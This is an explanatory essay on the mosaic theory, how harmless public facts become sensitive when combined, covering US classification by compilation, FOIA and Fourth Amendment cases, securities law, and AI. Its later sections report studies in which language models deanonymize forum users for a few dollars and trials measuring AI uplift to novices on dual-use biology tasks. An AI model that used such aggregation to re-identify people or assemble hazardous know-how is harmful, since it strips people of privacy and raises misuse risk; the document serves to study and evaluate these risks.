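# Classification by compilation: when harmless public facts become sensitive together, from state secrecy to AI

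## Deciding whether a compilation is secret: the rule and how courts review it

The mosaic theory is the claim that pieces of information with little value alone can reveal something significant when combined. Intelligence analysts rely on it when they work out another country's plans from newspapers, budgets and shipping records. The US government also relies on it to justify withholding its own harmless-looking records from the public. American secrecy law contains a formal version, classification by compilation, which lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional sensitive association or relationship. Lawyers have applied the same premise to privacy, police searches and securities trading. It now appears in arguments about what language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) can assemble from public sources.

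Hardly anyone disputes that harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. In *The Mosaic Theory*, the lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010) wrote that the controversy is over governments using this premise to justify withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that people would otherwise keep confidential.

A study of generative AI in the US military, from the Mack Institute at the Wharton School, gives the example of a satellite photograph of a field. The photograph alone may need no protection. Once an analyst adds the date, the time, the location and the satellite's orbit, the finished product may be highly classified, although each addition was unclassified too. This is because a reader can now match the picture to a particular satellite and judge from its sharpness how much detail that satellite can capture.

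Something close to this happened in 2019, after President Trump tweeted a picture of a rocket that had exploded on an Iranian launch pad. Spaceflight Now reported in *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad* that a journalist used the shadows to estimate that the picture was taken between 1:30 and 2:30 p.m. A graduate student then calculated from public orbital data that a secret satellite, USA-224, had passed over the site shortly after 2:10. Michigan Public (2022) explained that the picture itself came from that classified satellite, so the episode shows how people combine facts but is not an example of the compilation rule.

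The executive branch uses classification to restrict information to people it has cleared to see it. Information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, respectively, damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal records, subject to listed exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, and Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret. Requesters can sue when an agency refuses to release records, and most mosaic arguments reach a judge through these lawsuits.

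### The test

The current rule is section 1.7(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official who wants to classify a compilation has to establish four things.

1. Each item is unclassified when taken individually. If one of them is already Secret, the ordinary rule applies and the whole document takes the level of its most sensitive part.
2. The compiled items reveal an additional association or relationship. Bulk is not enough. A thousand unclassified photographs of fields in one folder are still unclassified, unless the folder shows something that no single photograph does.
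3. The association itself meets the order's standards for classification. It has to concern a listed subject, such as intelligence sources and methods or the capabilities of a system, and the official has to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.
4. The individual items do not already reveal the association. If the caption of the photograph names the satellite, the caption gives the secret away by itself, and the official should be asking whether to classify the caption.

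Section 1.1 adds a condition that matters a great deal outside government. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces, has someone produce for it, or controls. A hobbyist who matches a public photograph to public orbital data has made nothing that the order covers, however revealing the result. A government analyst who does the same work at the office has made a compilation that an official may stamp Secret. The facts and the inference are identical in the two cases. (Nuclear weapons information may be an exception, on the "born secret" reading of the Atomic Energy Act.)

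The order also instructs officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so. The same section gives no one a right to enforce that instruction in court, so it serves as advice to classifiers and does little for a requester.

Under the implementing rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), a compilation decision is normally "derivative", meaning that an employee applies a judgment a more senior official has already made, often in a written classification guide. If the compilation reveals a new aspect that meets the criteria for classification, the employee must refer it to an original classification authority, an official with delegated power to classify something for the first time. The White House order gives the agency 30 days to decide, and the employee protects the material in the meantime. This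 procedure depends on new combinations turning up at a rate that a small number of officials can handle.

Under the marking rule, every paragraph of a document may carry a "(U)" for unclassified while the top of the page reads Secret. The document must then include clear instructions on when the portions make up a classified compilation and when they do not. This seems to be the most useful safeguard in the scheme, because a classifier cannot write those instructions without working out which combination would cause damage.

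The rule took its present shape in 1995. President Reagan's Executive Order 12356 of 1982 had no separate clause on compilations, but it directed officials to classify information whose disclosure could cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information". That wording let an official classify a harmless item because of the damage it could cause in combination with other information. President Clinton's Executive Order 12958 of 1995 dropped the phrase and added the compilation clause, which requires that a compilation reveal an additional association that the individual items do not. The compilation test survived President Bush's amendments in the White House's *Executive Order 13292* (2003) and President Obama's replacement order of 2009. Under its text, officials classify the compilation and leave the individual items unclassified. In FOIA litigation, however, agencies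 have continued to use the mosaic theory to withhold individual items, as the cases below show.

The 2009 order is still in force, as *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirmed in August. This notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, also shows that review inside the executive branch is slow. The panel that hears final appeals over classification had more than 1,200 cases waiting, and over half had reached it because an agency missed a deadline.

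### What judges have accepted

The first of the leading cases, *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), concerned review before publication rather than a request for records. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, wanted to publish a magazine article and a book about the agency, and the government asked a court to make him submit his writing for review first. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed, but only for classified information that had not yet been published. The judges reasoned that an item that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene, and that courts are badly placed to acquire such a view. Courts repeat both points in almost every later case.

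The mosaic metaphor comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their overseas messages and wanted the government to say whether the agency had intercepted them. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. It argued that confirming or denying the interception of particular people's messages would help foreign intelligence services work out which channels the agency was watching. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears much of the country's FOIA litigation, accepted this argument and compared modern intelligence work to constructing a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous bits.

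Two years later, in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the same court applied the idea to a FOIA request. Morton Halperin, a former national security official, had asked for the CIA's fee agreements with private lawyers and the lawyers' bills. The agency released documents with the names and fees deleted. It argued that a lawyer's name would give a foreign intelligence service someone to watch, and that the size of a fee could hint at the size of a covert operation. The court upheld the deletions and compared each item of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which may help to place other pieces even when it has no obvious importance alone. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), the court upheld the classification of an actual compilation, a body of information on army combat units.

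The Supreme Court took up the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the people and institutions that had done research for MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour. Some of the research involved giving people drugs without their knowledge. The CIA withheld the names of the researchers and of 21 institutions. Its mosaic argument for withholding the institutions was that a knowledgeable reader who learned where the work took place might deduce who did it. The Court ruled for the CIA and quoted the jigsaw passage from *Halperin*.

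The Court decided *Sims* under Exemption 3 and the National Security Act of 1947, which made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. The CIA did not have to show an additional association, or damage at any of the three levels. The decision did not endorse classification by compilation, though agencies often cite it as if it had. Justice Marshall, who agreed only with the result, objected that the Court's broad reading of the statute let the CIA avoid the limits in Exemption 1.

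*Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003) extended the theory further beyond classified records. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the government detained more than a thousand people. Advocacy groups asked for their names, their lawyers' names, the dates and places of arrest and detention, and the reasons for holding them. The Justice Department refused under Exemption 7(A), which protects law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings. Two of the three judges agreed with the department. They reasoned that a full list could give terrorist groups a composite picture of the investigation and show them which of their members the government had found and which it had missed.

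Judge Tatel dissented. He accepted that judges owe the executive some deference on national security and that disclosing some of the details might well do harm. But he objected that the government had offered vague predictions about all the detainees together, including people with no known connection to terrorism, and that the majority had accepted them without making the government separate the dangerous disclosures from the harmless ones. The dissent is more persuasive on this point, because the mosaic theory explains why a list could be dangerous but does not by itself show that every entry is needed to make it dangerous.

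These decisions rest on a secrecy agreement, an evidentiary privilege, an intelligence statute and an exemption for police records. Of the cases described here, only *Taylor* concerned the classification of a compilation itself. The case law is therefore good evidence that judges will defer to an official's prediction about what an adversary could piece together, but much weaker evidence about how section 1.7(e) should apply to a disputed compilation.

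### Whether anyone can test a mosaic claim

In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, published an article about a Bureau exercise called "Operation Mosaic". He described how a requester could learn about sensitive sources and investigations by combining innocuous FOIA releases with records released at other times or with personal knowledge. Senior Judge Stephen Williams recounted the exercise in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on December 20, 2019. Williams did not report how the FBI had run the exercise or how often the combining had worked, so the opinion gives little evidence of how large the problem is.

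The court did not rule on the theory either. Ryan Shapiro, a researcher, had used FOIA to ask for the FBI's own files on Operation Mosaic, and the dispute was about the search. The FBI had first listed some files as responsive, then said they were irrelevant or had been destroyed. It described three others only as containing "counterintelligence and organized crime information", the two fields where Webster had thought the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest. The court reversed the judgment for the FBI on these files because it had not explained itself in enough detail. The Department of Justice's official summary, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019), therefore lists the decision under the adequacy of searches.

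The best-known criticism of this line of argument is David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, which the Yale Law Journal published in 2005, when Pozen was a law student. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify and that invite abuse, and argues for closer judicial scrutiny.

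The claim is unfalsifiable because the agency asserts that some adversary could combine the record with other pieces of information that the agency cannot list, and the requester cannot show that no such adversary exists. Seeing no harm would not disprove the claim either. If the agency withheld the record, that may be why no harm occurred, and if it released the record, the harm could be hidden, since a foreign service would not announce what it had learned.

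The government answers that judges see only one file, while intelligence officials see many. The Supreme Court adopted a version of this argument in *Sims*, holding that the Director's familiarity with the whole picture entitled his decisions to great deference. The argument has some force, because a judge cannot tell from a lawyer's invoice what a foreign service already knows about the operation behind it. But the government can make the same argument about every record an agency holds, including trivial ones, so it gives a judge no way to tell a good mosaic claim from a bad one.

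Some arithmetic shows why neither side can settle the matter by inspection. A set of n items has 2^n subsets. Taking away the empty set and the n subsets with a single item leaves the combinations of two or more:

2^n − n − 1

The photograph, the date, the location and the orbit are four items, which form 11 combinations of two or more. A careful person could check those quickly. Ten items form 1,013 combinations and twenty form 1,048,555. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the combinations of twenty items would need more than eight years of forty-hour weeks, and each further item slightly more than doubles the count.

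This count overstates the practical burden, because almost all the combinations reveal nothing and a sensible classifier starts from the secret and asks what would expose it. But the count also leaves out everything an adversary holds that the agency does not know about, which makes the burden larger. The count helps explain why mosaic claims are so easy to make. Any one of the twenty items belongs to 524,287 of the combinations, so it is hard to contradict an official who says that the item might contribute to a damaging one.

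Judges can limit the problem by refusing to accept the claim wholesale. In separate litigation, Shapiro and other requesters challenged the FBI's policy of withholding all the internal notes it had made over 25 years while processing requests for investigative files. The court rejected that policy in 2016, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Shapiro v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*. A year later, FOIA Advisor (2017) reported, Judge Randolph Moss allowed the FBI to withhold such notes case by case, where a savvy requester could use them to build a mosaic of protected information. This approach requires the agency to predict harm from a particular document, though it doesn't make that prediction testable. Courts could ask for more, such as a sealed statement of the association the agency fears and the kinds of items that would complete it. The marking rule already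 requires about as much from anyone who classifies a compilation.

### Language models inside the government

Everything above assumes that combining facts takes human effort. The Pentagon began to worry about that assumption soon after it started trying out language models. In February 2024, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led a Defense Department group on generative AI called Task Force Lima, was asked whether models might gather unclassified data and unintentionally reveal something classified. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models*, he had already heard the question about five times that day. "I can't officially say if it's a problem yet," he replied. But he was fairly confident that it could become one, since people could aggregate data this way before generative AI, and the models had added speed and access to vast amounts of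 material. His examples were operational details that together show where a unit will be and when, and maintenance manuals that reveal more jointly than separately. Lugo also noted that a model may make up a sensitive-looking result and the reader may not be able to tell, a difficulty that did not arise in the older cases.

Lugo's team was writing a classification guide for language models, which he said he had to finish before he could call the mission complete. Ten months later, the *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), recommended closing the task force as an independent unit. It mentions no finished guide and lists "classification by aggregation" among the subjects that still needed research and development.

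The department adopted AI without waiting for the research. Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026 that GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. The platform already had a version of Google's Gemini, and military versions of ChatGPT and Grok were being added.

The main government-wide guidance is ISOO (2026), Notice 2026-01 of March 30. It prohibits agency staff from entering classified information, or the controlled unclassified information that agencies must also safeguard, into AI systems that lack the required accreditation or protection. The notice contains no test for a compilation that a model produces from inputs everyone was free to enter, so agencies must rely on the 2009 order and its regulations to decide whether such a compilation is classified.

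The rules handle compilations generated by databases poorly. The Code of Federal Regulations sets a default for pages that a database generates in response to a query. If no mechanism exists to determine the right marking, the page takes the highest classification of anything in the database. When everything in the database is unclassified, the page is marked "unclassified", which is wrong if the query has assembled a sensitive compilation. The page can instead be referred to an original classification authority, but an employee must first notice that it reveals a new association, and an official must then have time to review it. The Mack Institute expects that a human will always have to be involved in such decisions. It also warns that overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence with allies.

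Outside users can run the same process on what agencies release. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, examined that risk in a 2026 thesis for the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*. FOIA does not require requesters to disclose their intent, so one person can file many requests over time and use AI to combine the results. According to Matt Seldon's summary, *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, such a requester could potentially reconstruct sensitive information, including patterns in law enforcement operations. Seldon describes no trial in which anyone did so. Among other reforms, Simmons proposes that agencies use AI tools to assess the risk of a disclosure before making it. Such a tool could compare a record with everything an agency has already released, which no FOIA officer has time to do. It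 still could not determine what else the requester has, and an agency that set it to assume the requester has every other relevant piece would find a reason to withhold almost anything.

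## Judging whom the combining harms or helps: privacy, police searches and securities analysis

In the secrecy cases, the government predicts what a stranger could piece together, and the public loses access to the records. Other areas of American law also recognize that harmless facts can reveal more when combined, but they reach different results. An agency may refuse to release a private person's compiled criminal record even when every entry is public. Police may need a warrant to collect a record of movements that anyone on the street could have seen. But a stock analyst may combine harmless facts into a valuable conclusion and trade on it. The results differ mainly because different people combine the facts and different people are harmed.

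### Public records and personal privacy

In the 1970s a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A state commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the men after they died. Their lawsuit for the records of the fourth, Charles Medico, took ten years to reach a Supreme Court decision, according to the Reporters Committee.

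In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the requesters sought only the public-record parts of Medico's "rap sheet", the FBI's summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment. They argued that he had almost no privacy interest in events that were already public. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them under Exemption 7(C) of FOIA, which covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to invade personal privacy without justification. The Court found a "vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

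The government used the term "practical obscurity" for what Medico stood to lose, the protection that scattered public records have because finding and joining them takes effort. The Court pointed out that the government had spent money compiling these files, which it would hardly have done if the contents were freely available. It also noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were public. But it found that a private citizen's rap sheet reveals little about how an agency does its job, which is what FOIA exists to expose. It therefore made the rule categorical for private citizens. That is hard on journalists, whose reason for asking in this case involved defence contracts and a member of Congress.

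The decision protects more than classification by compilation does, because it covers even collections that reveal no additional association. A rap sheet may reveal nothing that a patient searcher couldn't find, but the Court protected it because having it spares the reader the search. The privacy claim is also easier to test than a secrecy claim, because the person who would be harmed is known and a judge can read the compilation without guessing what a foreign intelligence service has in its files.

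In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the legal scholar Daniel Solove gave the standard description of this harm, which he called "aggregation" and treated as a separate privacy problem from surveillance or disclosure. People reveal small facts in different settings and expect each listener to know only a little. Combining those facts defeats that expectation, even if every disclosure was voluntary. Solove also warned that a compiled profile can mislead people who use it to make decisions about someone, because it strips facts of their context. On this view, the harm occurs when someone assembles the profile, whether or not a stalker or an employer later uses it.

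Practical obscurity depends on how hard it is to search, and language models have made searching much easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a language model with web search a description of each person. The model identified 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

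In a larger test, the researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, their method found 45.1% of the matches. An adaptation of an older technique that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews found 0.1%.

Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues comes close to measuring the mosaic effect. They split the posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles and tried to match the profiles using only what the person had written about films. At 90% precision, the share of users they matched rose from 3.1% when the profiles had one film in common to 48.1% when the profiles had ten or more in common.

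These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that their recall may be higher than it would be for the average account. They argue that the low rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks, but that seems right only where the person sought is usually among the candidates, as every target was in the matching tests just described. They also tried the model on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, published by Anthropic, an AI company. It produced 11 names, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they could not fully verify the matches.

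Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users online. The expense of investigating these users used to protect them, but AI models can now do similar work for a few dollars. The researchers do not claim that the models notice things a skilled investigator would miss.

In *Reporters Committee*, the Court treated information as private partly because it was not "freely available". As combining gets easier, more information becomes freely available in practice, so the legal interest in privacy could shrink as people become more exposed. The decision also covers only what agencies must release under FOIA, so it does not apply to a neighbour who uses a language model to compile someone's court history. The Court distinguished the FOIA question from whether someone can sue for invasion of privacy, and cited an earlier ruling that a state may not punish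 the publication of a rape victim's name taken from public records.

### Police tracking

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct one. Since 1967, courts have mostly decided what counts as a search by asking whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. Watching a car on a public road does not meet that test. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this principle to a radio beeper that helped officers follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin over some hours.

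In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police used a GPS device to record the movements of a suspect's car for 28 days. Every trip was on public roads, but the D.C. Circuit held that recording all of them over that period was a search. Judge Ginsburg quoted the passage from *Reporters Committee* about scattered records and applied it to movements. He wrote that a single trip to a gynaecologist's office reveals little about a woman, but that trip and a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later together suggest she may be pregnant. Orin Kerr, a law professor, named this approach the mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment.

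When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that there had been a search. The majority relied on the narrow ground that the police had trespassed on the car by installing the device. But five justices wrote or joined concurrences that supported some form of the mosaic theory. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, reasoned that people do not expect the police to record every movement of a car for so long, and that the tracking had "surely" become a search before the four-week mark. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to aggregate their movements in a way that lets it learn their politics, religion and sexual habits more or less at will.

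*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this protection to phone records. Police had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining them was a search, but left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

Judge Sentelle of the D.C. Circuit made the simplest objection, which Lawfare quotes in an essay defending the theory. He wrote that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that the sum of any number of zeros is also zero. The arithmetic is correct, but the objection assumes that observations together reveal only the sum of what each reveals separately. In Ginsburg's example, the information comes from the order of two visits, which neither visit reveals on its own.

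*The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) raised an objection that is harder to answer. It accepted that combining facts can expose intimate details, but argued that courts could not administer a rule based on this. Courts had always examined police conduct one step at a time. If 28 days of tracking is a search, a judge has to decide whether 14 days is too, or 3.6. A device that records one hour a day for 28 days might count as 28 days of tracking or as 28 hours. If the limit were seven days, police might track someone for five days, give up, and return years later for three more, and it is unclear whether the two periods should be added together.

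Deciding which data to count together is no easier. Kerr imagined six days of GPS tracking combined with three days of cell-site records and one day of officers watching in person, which courts could count as ten days of surveillance or six. If federal and state officers each tracked the same suspect for five days, courts would have to decide whether to add the two periods together. He argued that the technology would be obsolete by the time courts had answered such questions. He proposed instead declaring that certain steps are always searches, however little they reveal.

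Kerr's critics mostly conceded the difficulty but disputed his conclusion. The Cato Institute called his objections forceful but argued that some form of the mosaic view would be necessary, because technology was making it easy to carry out monitoring that would once have been too laborious and costly. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), Steven Bellovin described a proposal he and his colleagues had made to use machine learning to determine when a collection of observations becomes a mosaic. This would at least replace a judge's intuition with a measurement, but the answer would depend on the algorithm, and the permitted period of monitoring would presumably get shorter as algorithms improved.

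After *Carpenter*, some lower courts accepted the mosaic theory and others rejected it. Tokson (2020) discusses this split in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from a bank robbery in Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the bank. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres of the bank, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom the government charged with the robbery.

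The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Six justices disagreed, five of them in an opinion by Justice Kagan. She wrote that even short tracking can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the Fourth Amendment has never required an intrusion to go too far before it applies. In a footnote she asked whether the limit would be two hours or six days, how often the clock would reset, and whether parallel federal and state investigations would double the time allowed. Kerr had asked very similar questions in 2012, but Kagan used them against the government. Justice Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had distinguished long tracking from short, dissented and argued that the period here was too brief. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

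The mosaic theory helped bring location data under the Fourth Amendment, and the Court then made it unnecessary to measure the mosaic. Kerr had recommended roughly this kind of solution, a rule that a certain step is always a search, which is much easier to apply than a seven-day or 28-day limit. But Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, asked why an hour or two of digital tracking invades privacy when an officer could follow the same man for as long without it counting as a search. Kagan answered that the police are choosing their two hours from a database of everyone's movements, so a short request does little to limit their power.

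A rule about one kind of record does not address the combining of many kinds. *Chatrie* concerned data that police compelled a company to produce, but government agencies also buy data. A panel advising the US Director of National Intelligence warned, in a report declassified in 2023, that commercial data sold as anonymous can often be linked to named people using other commercial data. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought access to Webloc, a tool that uses commercial location data to show the phones in a chosen neighbourhood and where they go afterwards. A companion product, Tangles, which its maker markets as AI-powered, gathers information from social media.

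Kerr asked in 2012 whether the Fourth Amendment applies when a private party collects the data and the government only analyses it. *Chatrie* did not involve a purchase and leaves that question open. If courts look only at how officers acquired each record, an agency could buy location data, read public posts, look up licence-plate records and use AI to join the results, without any step counting as a search. The mosaic theory was meant for that situation and remains the better argument there, even though the line is hard to draw.

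### Stock analysts

Securities law treats combining as useful work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set out this position when it adopted Regulation FD, which bars companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. A company that gives an analyst material non-public information must also give it to the public. Information is "material" if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder.

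Suppose an analyst counts the lorries leaving a factory, reads the accounts of its suppliers and learns from the company that it has shortened a cleaning contract. The last fact isn't public, but no ordinary investor would care about it. Together the facts suggest that production is falling. According to the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the company has not broken the rule on selective disclosure by supplying an immaterial piece, even if that piece completes a "mosaic" that is material as a whole. The SEC said that analysts provide a valuable service by sifting such details and that it did not want to discourage them.

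The company may not exploit this by splitting up its own news. The SEC warned that material information remains material even if an issuer breaks it "into ostensibly non-material pieces". An official who privately tells an analyst that earnings will match the forecasts has probably violated the rule too, even though the message contains no surprise. The distinction is between a conclusion the analyst worked out and one the company delivered in parts. It can be hard to apply to a single conversation, but an investigator can check what the company knew and what its officials said.

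Unlike Regulation FD, which governs companies, insider trading law governs the people who trade. Raj Rajaratnam, the founder of the hedge fund firm Galleon Group, used the mosaic defence at his criminal trial in 2011, where his lawyers argued that he had traded on diligent research and public information. Prosecutors played recordings of his phone calls. In one, from October 2008, he told a colleague he had heard from a Goldman Sachs board member that the bank was going to lose $2 a share. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts of conspiracy and securities fraud.

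Galleon did do real research, but the defence failed because adding inside information to a mosaic of lawful facts does not make it lawful to trade on that information. This holds even if an analyst has 99 lawful facts and only one tip from a director. The judge told jurors they could convict if inside information was a factor, "however small", in a decision to trade, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013. The SEC had taken a similar approach in a rule it adopted alongside Regulation FD. Under that rule, people trade "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they buy or sell.

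Securities law therefore lets analysts profit from their skill at combining information, but restricts how they may obtain each piece. This works because the pieces have identifiable sources and because someone who owes a duty to the company has usually broken it by passing on the information. The same approach would not help Charles Medico, since every entry on his rap sheet came from a lawful public source. It also would not satisfy an intelligence agency worried about a reader who combines only unclassified records. Investors who trade against a well-informed analyst may lose money, but the law treats that as a fair result of better work, provided that nobody cheated to get the information.

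AI strains this arrangement. A detail is immaterial if its significance is not apparent to a reasonable investor, and a language model may make the significance of many more details apparent to anyone who asks. Companies could then safely tell analysts less in private. Tracing sources may also become harder. A fund could give a model thousands of documents and receive a recommendation to sell without any employee noticing that one document contained a leak. The SEC's rule of 2000, written with human traders in mind, does not make clear whether the fund was "aware" of the leaked information.

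## Measuring what a language model adds to public information: the evidence from biology

Researchers have tested the mosaic argument about AI most directly in biology. The field has a great deal of dual-use information, which serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm. Most of it is published in journals and textbooks that anyone can read. The worry is that a language model could assemble it for a person who could not have done so alone.

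The argument that a language model makes public information more dangerous is strongest if we grant that the model reveals no secrets. The relevant facts are scattered across specialist papers in several fields. A beginner doesn't know which of them matter, which ones later work has overturned, or how a result in one field bears on a problem in another. Nor can a beginner try every combination, because even twenty facts can be combined in more than a million ways. An expert could sort through the facts, but experts take years to train, and most would refuse to help with a weapon. A model can find and select the relevant facts, connect them across fields, explain them to the beginner, and answer follow-up questions for as long as it takes. If a shortage of willing experts has been protecting the public, such a model weakens that protection.

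In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they gave no new information "beyond what is already available on the internet". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites this conclusion to support its own sceptical view. But the commission's reasoning doesn't answer the mosaic argument, which grants that the facts are public. The commission may have been right about the models of the time, but finding out requires measuring whether people do better with them than without them.

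### The comparison with the internet

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance at a task that comes from having an AI system. Marginal risk is the risk a tool adds beyond what the person could already do with existing resources. When researchers use success at a task as a stand-in for risk, they calculate it like this:

marginal risk = chance of success with a model and the internet − chance of success with the internet alone

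Anthropic, describing its own trials, justifies the second term on the grounds that the fair comparison is with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Not all early studies made this comparison. Peppin and colleagues pointed out that a 2023 study, in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, had no internet-only group and so could not show what the chatbots had added. Two later studies, one by RAND with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100, included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant uplift.

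The subtraction gives a result in percentage points, but people tend to quote multiples, which can hide the size of the gain. Tripling a 20% chance of success adds 40 percentage points, while tripling a 0.1% chance adds 0.2. Harm also does not necessarily rise in proportion to success at a test task. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

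### Problems solved on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between access to language models and access to only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI access could check several leading models of 2025 against one another.

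Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points by the subtraction above. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but 17 is about 3.4 times 5. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy, because they label its 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval.

Models greatly improved novices' scores on a test of virology troubleshooting, from 5.1% without them to 27.7% with them. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%, so a more skilful user could probably have got more out of the same systems.

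Models did not help participants on a long virology design problem for which the researchers gave both groups the key published paper. Participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of what the models contributed on other problems was finding the right source. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants on this problem, and models sometimes refused to help with it. The result is therefore only modest evidence about which part of the mosaic argument matters most.

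In another analysis from the same study, however, answers written with models contained more corrections of major errors, while the amount of independent research did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does. The study can't show how much of the gains came from joining facts and how much from the models' reasoning about them.

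### The laboratory trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), a co-author of a trial designed to test whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work recalled that the answer was still unclear at the time.

The research group Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of 153 novices to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the novices had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together simulate the production of a virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they worked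 without human guidance. The assessors did not know which group each novice was in. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

The researchers had registered their main measure in advance: completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), with a P value of 0.759. The marginal difference is:

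4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% ≈ −1.4 percentage points

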